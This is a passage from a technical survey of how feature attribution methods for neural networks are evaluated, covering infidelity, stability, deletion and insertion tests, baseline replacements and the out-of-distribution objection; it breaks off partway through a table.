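Lenders in the United States face a similar choice, because a creditor that refuses an application must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that names the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to the profile of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that the resulting notice has the highest score on a variant of faithfulness correlation that draws groups of factors with the Shapley weights above.

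In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice listing the top two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Correcting the figure for credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

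Removing one factor at a time credits neither of two factors when either alone is enough to trigger a penalty, so Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should switch to this method.

### Infidelity on trained networks

Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity on randomly selected images from three datasets. They removed random square patches rather than scattered pixels, arguing that removing scattered pixels loses little information because the surrounding pixels contain much of the same information. Their own "Square" attribution is the least-squares optimum for those same perturbations.

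| Attribution | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so values can be compared only within a column. Square has the lowest infidelity in every column, as Yeh and colleagues expected, because it optimizes the quantity being measured. When they switched to the Shapley perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity for the same reason. The comparisons among the other methods are more informative, though they still hold only for square patches.

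In a study of whether low infidelity is useful to people, two classifiers were trained on pictures of birds and frogs with a caption beside each picture. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attributions and tried to tell which half the classifier was using. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient (infidelity 0.55), 50% with a smoothed gradient (0.38) and 53% with Integrated Gradients (0.35), all close to guessing. With the attribution that minimized infidelity (0), they were right 88% of the time. However, the perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image, so the optimal attribution was built to answer the same question the participants were asked. The study supports choosing perturbations to suit the question, but it is weak evidence that low infidelity helps in general.

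An attribution with zero infidelity can still do badly on other tests. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model, removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with those values has an infidelity of 0 under single removals, while two other attributions have infidelities of 25.5 and 28. But its top two features do worse than those of either other attribution on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because features 2, 3 and 4 have strong joint effects that single removals don't measure.

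Researchers still use infidelity widely. Zhu and colleagues list it with the insertion and deletion scores among the most representative faithfulness metrics, but they object that its perturbed images also fall outside the training distribution. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use networks they built by hand and reach a similar conclusion about perturbation tests.

### Max-sensitivity and stability

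Yeh and colleagues paired infidelity with a second measure, max-sensitivity, which has nothing to do with sensitivity-n despite the name. It is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

SENS(φ, x) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A low value means that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. The formula compares attributions with one another, not with the model's output, so it measures stability, not faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues point out that an attribution method gets a perfect 0 if it gives every input the same scores, even if those scores are meaningless. A faithful attribution may also have to change abruptly if the model does.

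Bhatt and colleagues' experiments, which used a similar measure, showed that a stable method can score poorly on faithfulness. On the hospital records, SHAP was the most stable of the six methods, with a maximum change of 0.006 against 0.019 for the next best, Integrated Gradients. But with subsets of 10 features, SHAP had the lowest faithfulness correlation under both baselines.

Stability and faithfulness can also improve together. SmoothGrad averages an attribution over many slightly noisy copies of the input, and Yeh and colleagues prove that this kind of smoothing can lower infidelity under certain conditions. On MNIST, smoothing the gradient (not multiplied by the input) reduced max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, smoothing guided backpropagation reduced max-sensitivity from 1.09 to 0.41 but left infidelity at 0.15.

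## What is put in place of a removed input

When Bhatt and colleagues tested attributions for the sepsis network, the best-scoring method depended on whether they replaced removed values with zeros or with averages. A replacement can distort a test by leaving behind information about the feature it was supposed to remove, or by adding information that was never in the input.

Suppose a classifier recognises a black cat on a white sofa, and it relies on the cat rather than the sofa. An accurate attribution ranks the cat's pixels first, so a deletion test with a black baseline starts by painting them black. Because they were already black, the picture hardly changes, the probability of "cat" stays high, and the attribution scores poorly. An attribution that ranked the sofa first would score better, because painting the sofa black makes the cat's outline disappear.

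Attribution methods can also miss features that match the baseline. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) ran Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on a photograph of a killer whale, and the result did not highlight the black parts of the animal. The method scales each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. A deletion test that also paints pixels black can't detect this mistake, because blackening those pixels doesn't change the output.

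The problem also affects medical images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) removed patches from brain scans by setting them to zero, and they note that some scans already contained black patches. They counted a patch as removed even if it was already black, so a scan with half its patches "removed" may have lost much less than half its content.

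In tabular data, zero can be a meaningful value. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a health model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If blood sugar were set to zero, this model would treat the patient as having a fatal condition. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) adds the case of a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where zero is the first category. But if a column has been rescaled to have an average of zero, a zero baseline is the average value.

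### The fixed replacements for images

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, see no clear justification for any of the usual replacements. The informal argument for black is that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. Jain and colleagues reply that black is still an arbitrary choice if it covers only part of the image or if the model adds constant terms.

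The table shows what the common replacements would do to the cat.

| Replacement | What the cat's pixels become | What this leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | Black, as before | Leaves the whole cat |
| Average or median colour of the dataset | A flat, cat-shaped patch | Leaves the outline |
| Random colour | A flat patch in an arbitrary colour | Leaves the outline and may add a misleading colour |
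| Average colour of the photograph | A flat patch, paler than the cat | Leaves the outline and the overall colour of the scene |
| Blur | A dark smudge | Leaves the rough shape and colour |
| Random noise | Coloured grain | Leaves the outline and adds an unusual texture |
| Pixels shuffled across the whole image | Black and white specks | Leaves the photograph's mix of colours |
| Pixels shuffled within a small area | Mostly black | Leaves most of the cat |

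Replacing pixels with a fixed colour changes nothing where the image already has that colour. Black fails on a black cat, and Bach and colleagues noted that grey fails on a grey road. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that replacing pixels with a mean or other fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. Even when the new colour differs from the old one, if an attribution covers the cat exactly, replacing those pixels leaves a cat-shaped patch that a classifier may still recognise.

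Blurring changes a pixel only as far as it differs from its neighbours, so the middle of a large plain area hardly changes. Sturmfels and colleagues warn that a blurred baseline is therefore biased towards fine detail. Replacing a pixel with random noise doesn't depend on its neighbours, but the random value can be close to the original, so they suggest averaging over several draws. Noise centred on the original pixel values removes less information, because a small amount of it leaves the picture recognisable.

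Sturmfels and colleagues also consider a maximum distance baseline, which moves every pixel as far as possible from its original value. This would turn the black cat white instead of leaving it unchanged, but the resulting image resembles a photographic negative and contains a lot of information about the original. The sign flip that Bach and colleagues used on black-and-white digits works the same way.

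Spectral replacements use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets where its light and dark bands fall). Scrambling the phases keeps the balance of coarse and fine patterns but destroys the arrangement that forms objects. Scrambling the magnitudes keeps the phases, which carry much of the information about where edges lie.

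The pattern of removal can also add information. Jain and colleagues blacked out scattered patches of a photograph of a flatworm, and the convolutional network ResNet-50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle, which it slightly resembled. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses this effect to explain why removing pixels at random sometimes changes predictions more than removing them in an orderly way. If removing pixels added no information, a random order should be the worst one on average. But because a scattered pattern can add misleading evidence, a method can score below random for reasons unrelated to its ranking.

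### Words, mask tokens and attention

Jain and colleagues say that words are easier to remove from text than parts of an image are to remove from the image. Sridhar and colleagues disagree and list words in a tokenized sequence among the features that one can't truly remove. Deleting a word avoids the need for a replacement, but it also shifts the position of every later word and can change what the sentence claims. For example, deleting "not" from "This is not a good film" turns criticism into praise.

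A placeholder keeps the other words in position. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, Sridhar and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS", which left some questions consisting mostly of that odd string. Some language models were trained to predict words hidden behind a mask token, so they have seen that token more often than an invented string, though a text made up mostly of mask tokens may still be unusual. Padding tokens bring short texts up to the length of longer ones in the same batch. Models normally ignore them, so a padding token that the model does process is also an unusual input.

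Attention masking removes a token without substituting another. It sets the attention weight on the token to zero in every layer, so no other token can use information from it, and scales up the remaining weights so they add to one. The other tokens keep their original positions, leaving a gap where the masked token was.

Jain and colleagues did something similar with images. A vision transformer (ViT) turns each patch of a photograph into a token that includes the patch's position, so they could drop the tokens for the removed patches and run the network on the rest. When they did this to the flatworm image, the network either kept its original answer or gave a related one, "sea slug". A convolutional network can't skip patches because its filters slide across a complete grid of pixels. Dropping tokens avoids having to choose a replacement colour, but the network still has to classify an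 incomplete picture.

### Early comparisons of baselines

The first systematic comparisons mostly varied the baseline inside the attribution method and judged the result with a deletion test. Sturmfels and colleagues used several baselines to compute attributions for 1,000 photographs that the convolutional network Inception V4 had classified correctly. They then removed the top-ranked pixels, either by replacing them with a mean value or by blurring them. Attributions whose baselines were other training images or uniform noise did better than most on both tests. Attributions with a blurred baseline did about as well when the test removed pixels by blurring. Sturmfels and colleagues asked whether the uniform noise baseline would likewise gain from a test that replaced pixels with uniform noise, but left that experiment for later.

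They also tried removing a whole box centred on the attribution's centre of mass, because much of a single removed pixel's value can be inferred from its neighbours. All the methods then scored about the same, and only slightly better than random scores. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, where a box based on random scores is also centred.

Haug and colleagues repeated the exercise on five tabular datasets with four attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. They masked the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. Averages over training rows, constants, blurred values and Gaussian noise around the original generally did well. Uniform noise and the maximum distance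 baseline often did not clearly outperform a random one, although uniform noise had done well on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the real data, and that uniform noise produces rows unlike any in a table. Because they always masked features with noise, their results don't show what would change with a different removal operator.

The choice of fill colour alone can greatly change a LIME explanation. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the same predictions with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. For a ViT with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens requires no fill colour, so the agreement is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

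### How the choice changes the ranking of methods

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tried eleven replacements in the test itself: zero, a random colour, uniform noise, normal noise, the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, the median colour, shuffling across the whole image, shuffling within a small area, scrambling the magnitudes, and scrambling the phases. They did not include blur, the standard starting point for insertion. Their normal noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, about two-thirds of its draws fall outside the possible range.

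In the deletion test, the ranking of over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs depended heavily on what replaced the removed input, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable replacement. The insertion ranking was much steadier in a comparison covering 14,000 explanations and all eleven replacements. On a ViT, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking became slightly unstable too.

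A ranking of attribution methods can stay the same when the replacement changes and still be wrong. Picard and colleagues think insertion gives steady rankings because it starts from an image far from the training data, which favors any method that quickly brings the image closer to that data. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score did not remove the dependence on the replacement.

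Møller and colleagues found a more stable ranking in 2026, using the same difference between the two scores. They compared three methods on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and filled the removed pixels with noise, zeros or blur. Their own method came first each time, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third, although RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients was 0.128 with noise but only 0.038 with blur. This result doesn't contradict the instability that Picard and colleagues found, because three methods this far apart are less likely to swap places than fifteen with similar scores, and Møller and colleagues had trained their own method on all three kinds of fill.

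### A linear model with three features

Picard and colleagues argue that the instability can arise even in a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, where wᵢ is the weight on feature i. Their deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each removal.

Setting feature i to zero changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ. Suppose that uᵢ is the feature removed at step i, out of d features. Its removal affects the output at that step and every later one, which makes d − i + 1 steps in total, so the deletion score is

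constant − Σ (d − i + 1) · w(uᵢ)x(uᵢ)

Removing the features with the largest wᵢxᵢ first gives the lowest score. Gradient × input ranks the features in this order, and so do occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

Their second operator adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 to the feature. The average of the noise is ½, so the output changes by +wᵢ/2 on average, regardless of xᵢ. The expected score is now

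constant + Σ (d − i + 1) · w(uᵢ)/2

For added noise, Picard and colleagues conclude that the best order puts the largest weights first, which is the order given by the plain gradient. However, the sign in front of the sum is now positive, so that order produces the highest deletion score instead of the lowest, and the best order puts the smallest weights first. Their proof for the zero baseline leaves out the minus sign but still states the correct order, and they reuse its reasoning for added noise.

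For example, take three features with weights (4, 3, 1) and values (0.25, 0.8, 0.6), and let b be zero. The output is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 4. The table gives the deletion score for four orders under each operator, including a third operator that replaces the feature with uniform noise instead of adding noise to it. A lower score is better.

| Order of removal | Set to zero | Add noise | Replace with noise |
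|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 (gradient × input) | **2.2** | 21.0 | 11.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 (plain gradient) | 3.6 | 21.5 | 13.1 |
| 3, 2, 1 (smallest weight first) | 4.4 | **18.5** | 10.9 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2.6 | 19.5 | **10.1** |

For instance, adding noise to the three features in the plain gradient's order raises the average output from 4 to 6, then 7.5, then 8. The last three values add up to 21.5, and no other order gives a higher total. The gradient identifies the features whose noise changes the output fastest, but the noise raises the output, which a deletion test counts as failure.

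Their broader claim holds after the correction, because each operator in the table still has a different best order. The same correction applies to insertion, where smallest-weight-first is again the best order under added noise. But adding noise is a strange way to remove a feature, because the original value is still part of the sum. If the noise averaged zero, the linear model's average output wouldn't change, and every order would tie.

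The experiments replaced pixels with uniform noise, a case that the proposition about added noise doesn't cover. In a linear model, if the replacement values for feature i average mᵢ, the output falls by wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) on average, so the best order ranks features by that quantity. Uniform noise and a constant value of ½ therefore produce the same expected score. A deep network can respond very differently to random coloured pixels and a flat grey patch, even if their averages match.

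### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues propose that a good replacement should remove as much information as possible from the region it covers and keep the altered image close to the training data. They measured the removal of information by the network's logits, reasoning that an image with little recognisable content should produce low ones. They measured closeness to the training data by the distance between the network's internal activations for the altered image and those for the nearest training image. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that network.

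None of the eleven replacements did well on both measurements. Those that lowered the logits more also moved the images further from the training data, while those that kept the images close left more of their content in place. The measurements aren't fully independent, however, because logits can fall either when information is removed or when the network reacts to an unusual image, and the size of the drop doesn't show which happened.

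Picard and colleagues also gave the network images made up entirely of the replacement. An image with no information should give every class nearly the same logit, but for most of the replacements, the network confidently predicted a class. An image that looks blank to a person can contain evidence for a network, and what counts as blank depends on the network's design and training. They conclude that the replacement should be specific to the model. They also want it to be independent of the image, because a fill derived from the rest of the photograph can restore the information the test is meant to remove.

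### A baseline made for one model

Their proposed baseline uses feature visualisation, a technique that starts with an image and adjusts it until it produces a chosen response inside a network. People normally use it to find the image that most excites some part of a network. Picard and colleagues instead look for an image that produces no activation in the penultimate layer, just before the network computes its class scores. They describe the image by its Fourier magnitudes r and phases φ, keep the magnitudes fixed at the average for the dataset so that the result has some of the structure of real photographs, and solve

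φ* = argmin ‖g(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

where F⁻¹ turns the magnitudes and phases back into an image and g is the network up to its penultimate layer. If the search succeeds fully, nothing about the image reaches the final layer, and the class scores are just that layer's built-in constants. The deletion test then replaces removed pixels with the corresponding pixels of this image.

They made such baselines for nine models, and the images varied a lot with the architecture, the training data and how the training images had been altered. On the two measurements, the new baseline was a better compromise than the fixed replacements, removing more information while staying closer to the training data.

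Part of that advantage comes from how the baseline is constructed. Zero activation in the penultimate layer guarantees low evidence for every class. It also limits the distance to the training data, because the distance from zero to the nearest training image is the size of the smallest training activation. These guarantees cover only the complete baseline image. During a deletion test, the network mostly receives photographs with pieces of the baseline pasted into them. The search doesn't optimise for those mixtures, so the evidence for using the baseline in them is the measured trade-off.

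Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image, because the optimisation problem can have many local solutions. The method also requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through an online interface. It improves the altered images, but this doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate, since there is still no known correct ranking to compare it with.

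Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also choose a baseline to suit the model, but for computing attributions. They search for it on the decision boundary, where the model's scores for different classes are tied. Izzo and colleagues had made an earlier proposal of this kind, which Haug and colleagues described but did not include in their experiments because no code was available. An input on the boundary can still contain information about the classes. A picture with a cat on one side and an equally clear dog on the other could lie on the boundary between "cat" and "dog", and pasting either half into a photograph would add strong evidence for one of them.

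## The out-of-distribution objection and the evidence for it

A deletion test treats a fall in the model's output as evidence that the removed features mattered. The out-of-distribution objection attacks this inference:

1. Removing features can lower the output because the model has lost information it was using.
2. It can also lower the output because the altered input is unlike the training data, and training did nothing to settle how the model responds to such inputs.
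3. The deletion curve shows only the combined change.
4. A fall in the output therefore doesn't establish that the removed features mattered.

Suppose f*(S) is the output the model would give if the features in S were missing but the input still looked familiar. The measured fall then splits into two parts:

f(x) − f(r(x, S)) = [f(x) − f*(S)] + [f*(S) − f(r(x, S))]

The first bracket is the effect of the lost information, and the second is the effect of the strange input. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and f*(S) is 0.3, lost information accounts for 0.6 of the fall and strangeness for 0.1. If f*(S) is 0.8, lost information accounts for 0.1 and strangeness for 0.6. The measured fall is 0.7 in both cases. Nobody can get f*(S) directly from the model, and researchers disagree about how to define it.

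The strangeness term can also be negative, because networks sometimes give confident answers to meaningless inputs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which a handwritten-digit classifier was 91% confident about an image of random noise. If a network still confidently predicts "dog" after the dog's pixels have been deleted, an accurate attribution gets a poor deletion score.

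*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) credits Hooker and colleagues (2019) with the most concrete statement of the objection: when a model does worse on altered inputs, it is hard to tell whether "distribution shift" or the loss of information is responsible. Their remedy, ROAR, removes the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data and trains a new model on what is left, so that the test inputs resemble those the model was trained on. Because the result describes the new model and a whole set of attributions, it can't show why the original model made a particular prediction.

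### What the test shows about a single model

Hase and colleagues think Hooker and colleagues' version of the objection fails for a single trained model. If a researcher replaces some words and the model's confidence drops, the replacement unambiguously caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data, so on this view f*(S) isn't a property of the model under test. This is also the most direct defence of deletion tests, because it treats a model's response to a masked input as a fact about that model, however odd the input.

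They nevertheless object to the usual tests because of how people understand the results. They call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, when it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. Someone who is told that a word was important expects to learn how the model learned to treat that word as evidence. But when the test input is unlike anything in the training data, the model's response depends heavily on factors the data didn't determine, including the model's prior (the tendencies built into it before it sees the data) and the random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of the training examples.

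Their example uses BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose BERT is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and each word's importance is measured by replacing it with the mask token. Every input is one word long, so every replacement produces the same input, a lone mask token. The importance of "awful" is then f("awful") − f(mask), where f is the predicted probability that the input is negative, and nothing in the dictionary determines f(mask). Two training runs with different seeds could agree about every word and both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If one run gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9, the importance of "awful" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

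How much the objection matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer whose system will often receive incomplete inputs may want to know how it responds to gaps, and a deletion test that reproduces those gaps would not mislead her. Hase and colleagues infer people's expectations from the standard description of attributions, not from a survey. Random seeds also affect a model's answers to familiar inputs, though less. Hase and colleagues' main experiments don't measure how much models with different seeds disagree about the importance of individual words.

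### Removing the same features in different ways

One way to separate the two causes is to remove the same features by several methods. If the results differ, the choice of features can't be the reason. Hase and colleagues did this with BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019. They trained each with ten random seeds on two tasks: deciding how one sentence bears on the truth of another (SNLI), and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

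- deleting the tokens and closing the gap
- replacing them with the mask token
- replacing their vectors with zeros
- hiding them with attention masking
- averaging the model's predictions over plausible words supplied by a language model

The mask token and attention masking reduced accuracy the least. On the film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deleted tokens than with attention masking. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

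Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered text is to the model. Comparing zero vectors with mask tokens supports this reading well, since neither replacement contains information about the missing word. The result for plausible words is harder to interpret, because accuracy can fall even when the text looks familiar. For example, a language model might fill the gap in "a ___ film" with "terrible", which makes a normal phrase but adds false evidence.

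Jain and colleagues found in 2022 that blacking out regions of an image skews a network's predictions as a whole towards unrelated classes, disrupts individual predictions, and makes the network worse at using the parts of the image that are still visible. They call this distortion missingness bias. Lost information could make a network unsure, but it doesn't readily explain a pull towards unrelated classes or trouble with the pixels that remain.

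Dropping patches from a ViT's input instead of painting them black reduced the bias substantially. This supports the objection, because the network loses the same patches without processing black ones. However, ViTs differ from convolutional networks in other ways, so comparing the two architectures isolates the effect of the replacement less well than Hase and colleagues' comparison of replacements within one model. Dropping also works only for whole patches, so it can't test a ranking of individual pixels.

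Models can also be more confident about a fragment of a text than about the whole text. Hase and colleagues searched for sets of tokens, between 5% and 50% of each text, that would preserve BERT's confidence in its original prediction. On SNLI, the sets found by their best search method made BERT 1.65 points more confident on average than the complete text did. For BERT models that had also been trained on text with tokens removed, confidence on the best sets was 14.16 points lower than on the complete text. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a subset that pushes confidence to an extreme.

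That contrast did not appear on Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about medical articles, where the best fragments raised confidence by about 20 points for both kinds of model. A fragment can raise confidence without being strange, because the rest of the text may contain evidence against the prediction.

### Networks with a known answer

The correct attributions for an ordinary trained network are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether out-of-distribution inputs make a test less accurate. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in AttributionLab by setting the weights of their networks by hand, so that they knew which input features each network used.

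Designing only the data would not have been enough. In one of their experiments, a network trained on artificial images with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. A faithful attribution would have been scored as wrong if the correct answer had been based on how the images were made.

Their main hand-built network identifies the most common colour among the patches in an image. Its early layers detect pixels of preset colours, later layers count them, and the output converts the counts into probabilities. Every pixel in a coloured patch affects the count equally, so the correct attribution is known exactly.

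Zhang and colleagues made two versions of the network. One ignores any colour it was not built to recognise. In the other, an unknown colour activates extra channels with random connections to the counting layers, which makes the counts wrong. The two versions behave identically on ordinary images in this dataset, which contain only known colours, but differ when a test paints pixels a new colour.

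The researchers ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the correct answer, then ranked them again with three perturbation tests. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the correct ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Response to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
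| Responds unpredictably | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

All three tests became less accurate when the network responded unpredictably to unknown colours, and the insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the correct one. The versions differ only in this response, so it must have caused the drop. Some of the effect may come through the attributions, because methods such as occlusion also feed altered images to the network.

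The top row shows that strange inputs are not the only problem. Even when the network ignored unknown colours, the insertion ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the correct one.

The experiment shows that a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can be enough to spoil a comparison between attribution methods. Its figures don't measure how much damage such inputs do in a trained network, because Zhang and colleagues designed the unpredictable response themselves. They acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and they did not test transformers.

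### How unusual the test inputs are

Zhu and colleagues measured how easily a detector could tell altered test images from ordinary photographs. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, eleven attribution methods and two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They reported the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

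| Test that produced the images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.877 | 0.878 |
| Infidelity | 0.780 | 0.818 |

Images with gaps filled by a generative model scored lower, at 0.686 and 0.645. The standard test images were about as easy to detect for the ViT as for the ResNet, so using a transformer doesn't by itself solve the problem.

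The two groups still overlapped. When Zhu and colleagues set the detector for ResNet-50 to recognise 95% of one group, it misclassified 36% of the other group for insertion and deletion, and 77% for infidelity. The results average over images with 10% to 90% of their pixels masked, so they don't show how much a tester can remove before an image becomes unusual.

The differences between the tests may come from the replacements Zhu and colleagues used. In their example images, the removed pixels are black for insertion and deletion, random noise for sensitivity-n, and blurred for infidelity. Ancona and colleagues' original sensitivity-n test sets removed features to zero, so the values of 0.877 and 0.878 may not apply to it. A tester can also use the infidelity formula with black squares, so the lower value for infidelity doesn't mean that the formula produces more natural images.

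A deeper problem is that the detector relies on energy, a quantity computed from the network's class scores, so an image with weak evidence for every class tends to look unusual. If someone removed a dog from a photograph and left a natural-looking lawn, the class scores could fall simply because the dog was gone. A high AUROC therefore partly reflects lost information, and supporting the objection requires separating that from unfamiliarity.

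Zhu and colleagues also regard erratic deletion curves as a symptom of unfamiliar inputs. They measured how steadily confidence fell using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if confidence falls at every step and near 0 if there is no clear trend. On ResNet-50, τ was 0.22 for Integrated Gradients and 0.79 for the steadiest method. But a curve can also rise because an attribution with negative scores ranks evidence against the prediction last, and removing that evidence should raise the output. Kendall's τ also ignores the size of each change, so a rise from 0.010 to 0.011 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

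Picard and colleagues marked the steps in which the first 80% of the area under each insertion and deletion curve accumulated, and measured how far the images at those steps were from the training data. Most of the insertion area came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion area came from a few early steps, when the images were still close to the training data. They summarize this by saying that 80% of the insertion score is computed on out-of-distribution images, but the 80% is a cut-off they chose, not a measured share of such images.

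They conclude that insertion mainly reflects how a model handles unfamiliar images, and that deletion could be reliable with a good enough replacement. The conclusion about deletion doesn't follow from where the area accumulates, because a good deletion score is a small area and so depends on the output staying low during the later steps, when the images are most altered.

For example, suppose that with two attributions, the output falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.02 over the first fifth of the removals. It then stays at 0.02 with one attribution and drops to zero with the other, so the deletion AUCs are 0.108 and 0.092. At least 85% of each area comes from the first fifth of the curve, but the entire difference of 0.016 comes from the heavily altered images after it. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between RISE and LIME in Petsiuk and colleagues' original deletion test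 on ResNet50.

### Whether the ranking of methods survives

Even if unfamiliar inputs distort the scores, the tests might still compare attribution methods fairly, because they use the same model and the same replacement for every method. If the distortion lowers every curve by the same amount at each step, the areas under the curves all shift equally and the ranking stays the same.

In the sentiment dictionary, for example, raising the mask token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers every word's importance by 0.4, so the words stay in the same order. With longer inputs, however, the effect can depend on which features are missing.

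Suppose one attribution marks a compact region of a photograph and another marks the same number of pixels scattered across it. Removing the compact region lowers the model's output by 0.45: 0.40 because information is lost and 0.05 because the altered image is out of distribution. Removing the scattered pixels lowers it by 0.50, with 0.20 from the first cause and 0.30 from the second. The deletion test therefore ranks the scattered attribution higher, even though its pixels contained half as much of the information the model was using.

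Subtracting the score of a random ranking doesn't fix this. It gives every method the same correction, while the damage differs between them.

The AttributionLab results partly support the defence. When the network responded unpredictably, deletion and sensitivity-n kept much of their correlation with the correct ranking. Deletion's fell from 0.61 to 0.47 and sensitivity-n's from 0.81 to 0.65, while insertion lost nearly all of its correlation. Picard and colleagues' results on trained networks are less encouraging for deletion, because changing the replacement changed the ranking of methods. The defence is most plausible when the methods being compared mark regions of similar shape and size, since the damage is then more likely to be similar.

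### Discounting unfamiliar inputs

Qiu and colleagues proposed a correction called Deletion+, which gives less weight to outputs on unfamiliar images. They train a separate network to compare an image's internal features with those typical of each class. The image's highest similarity to any class becomes its inlier score s, scaled so that the original image gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0. Training this network on four graphics processors took 68 minutes for Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, and 144 hours for ImageNet.

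Deletion+ multiplies each output on the deletion curve by the inlier score before taking the area:

Deletion+ = ∫ p(θ) · s(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the model's output after the test removes a fraction θ of the pixels, from 0 to 1. The reasoning is that a high probability on an unfamiliar image is untrustworthy and should count for less. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid crediting unreliable confidence. In a deletion test, though, a low score is good, so the discount makes the attribution look better than it should.

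Suppose that removing the top-ranked pixels leaves the probability of "dog" at 0.8, which is evidence that the attribution missed something important. If the altered image has an inlier score of 0.1, multiplying the two shrinks the image's contribution to 0.08, almost as if the probability had collapsed. An attribution can therefore improve its score by making the image stranger without lowering the output. Multiplying by the inlier score also doesn't address the main worry, that the output may fall because the image is strange. If strangeness has already lowered the output to 0.1, the multiplication makes the result look even better.

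Qiu and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. They compared RISE with RISE+, a version that uses the same inlier scores to compute the attribution. The last two columns below show each Deletion+ score divided by the corresponding deletion score. This ratio is the average inlier score along the curve, weighted toward steps where the output was high.

| Dataset and classifier | Deletion: RISE | Deletion: RISE+ | Deletion+: RISE | Deletion+: RISE+ | Average inlier score: RISE | Average inlier score: RISE+ |
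|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
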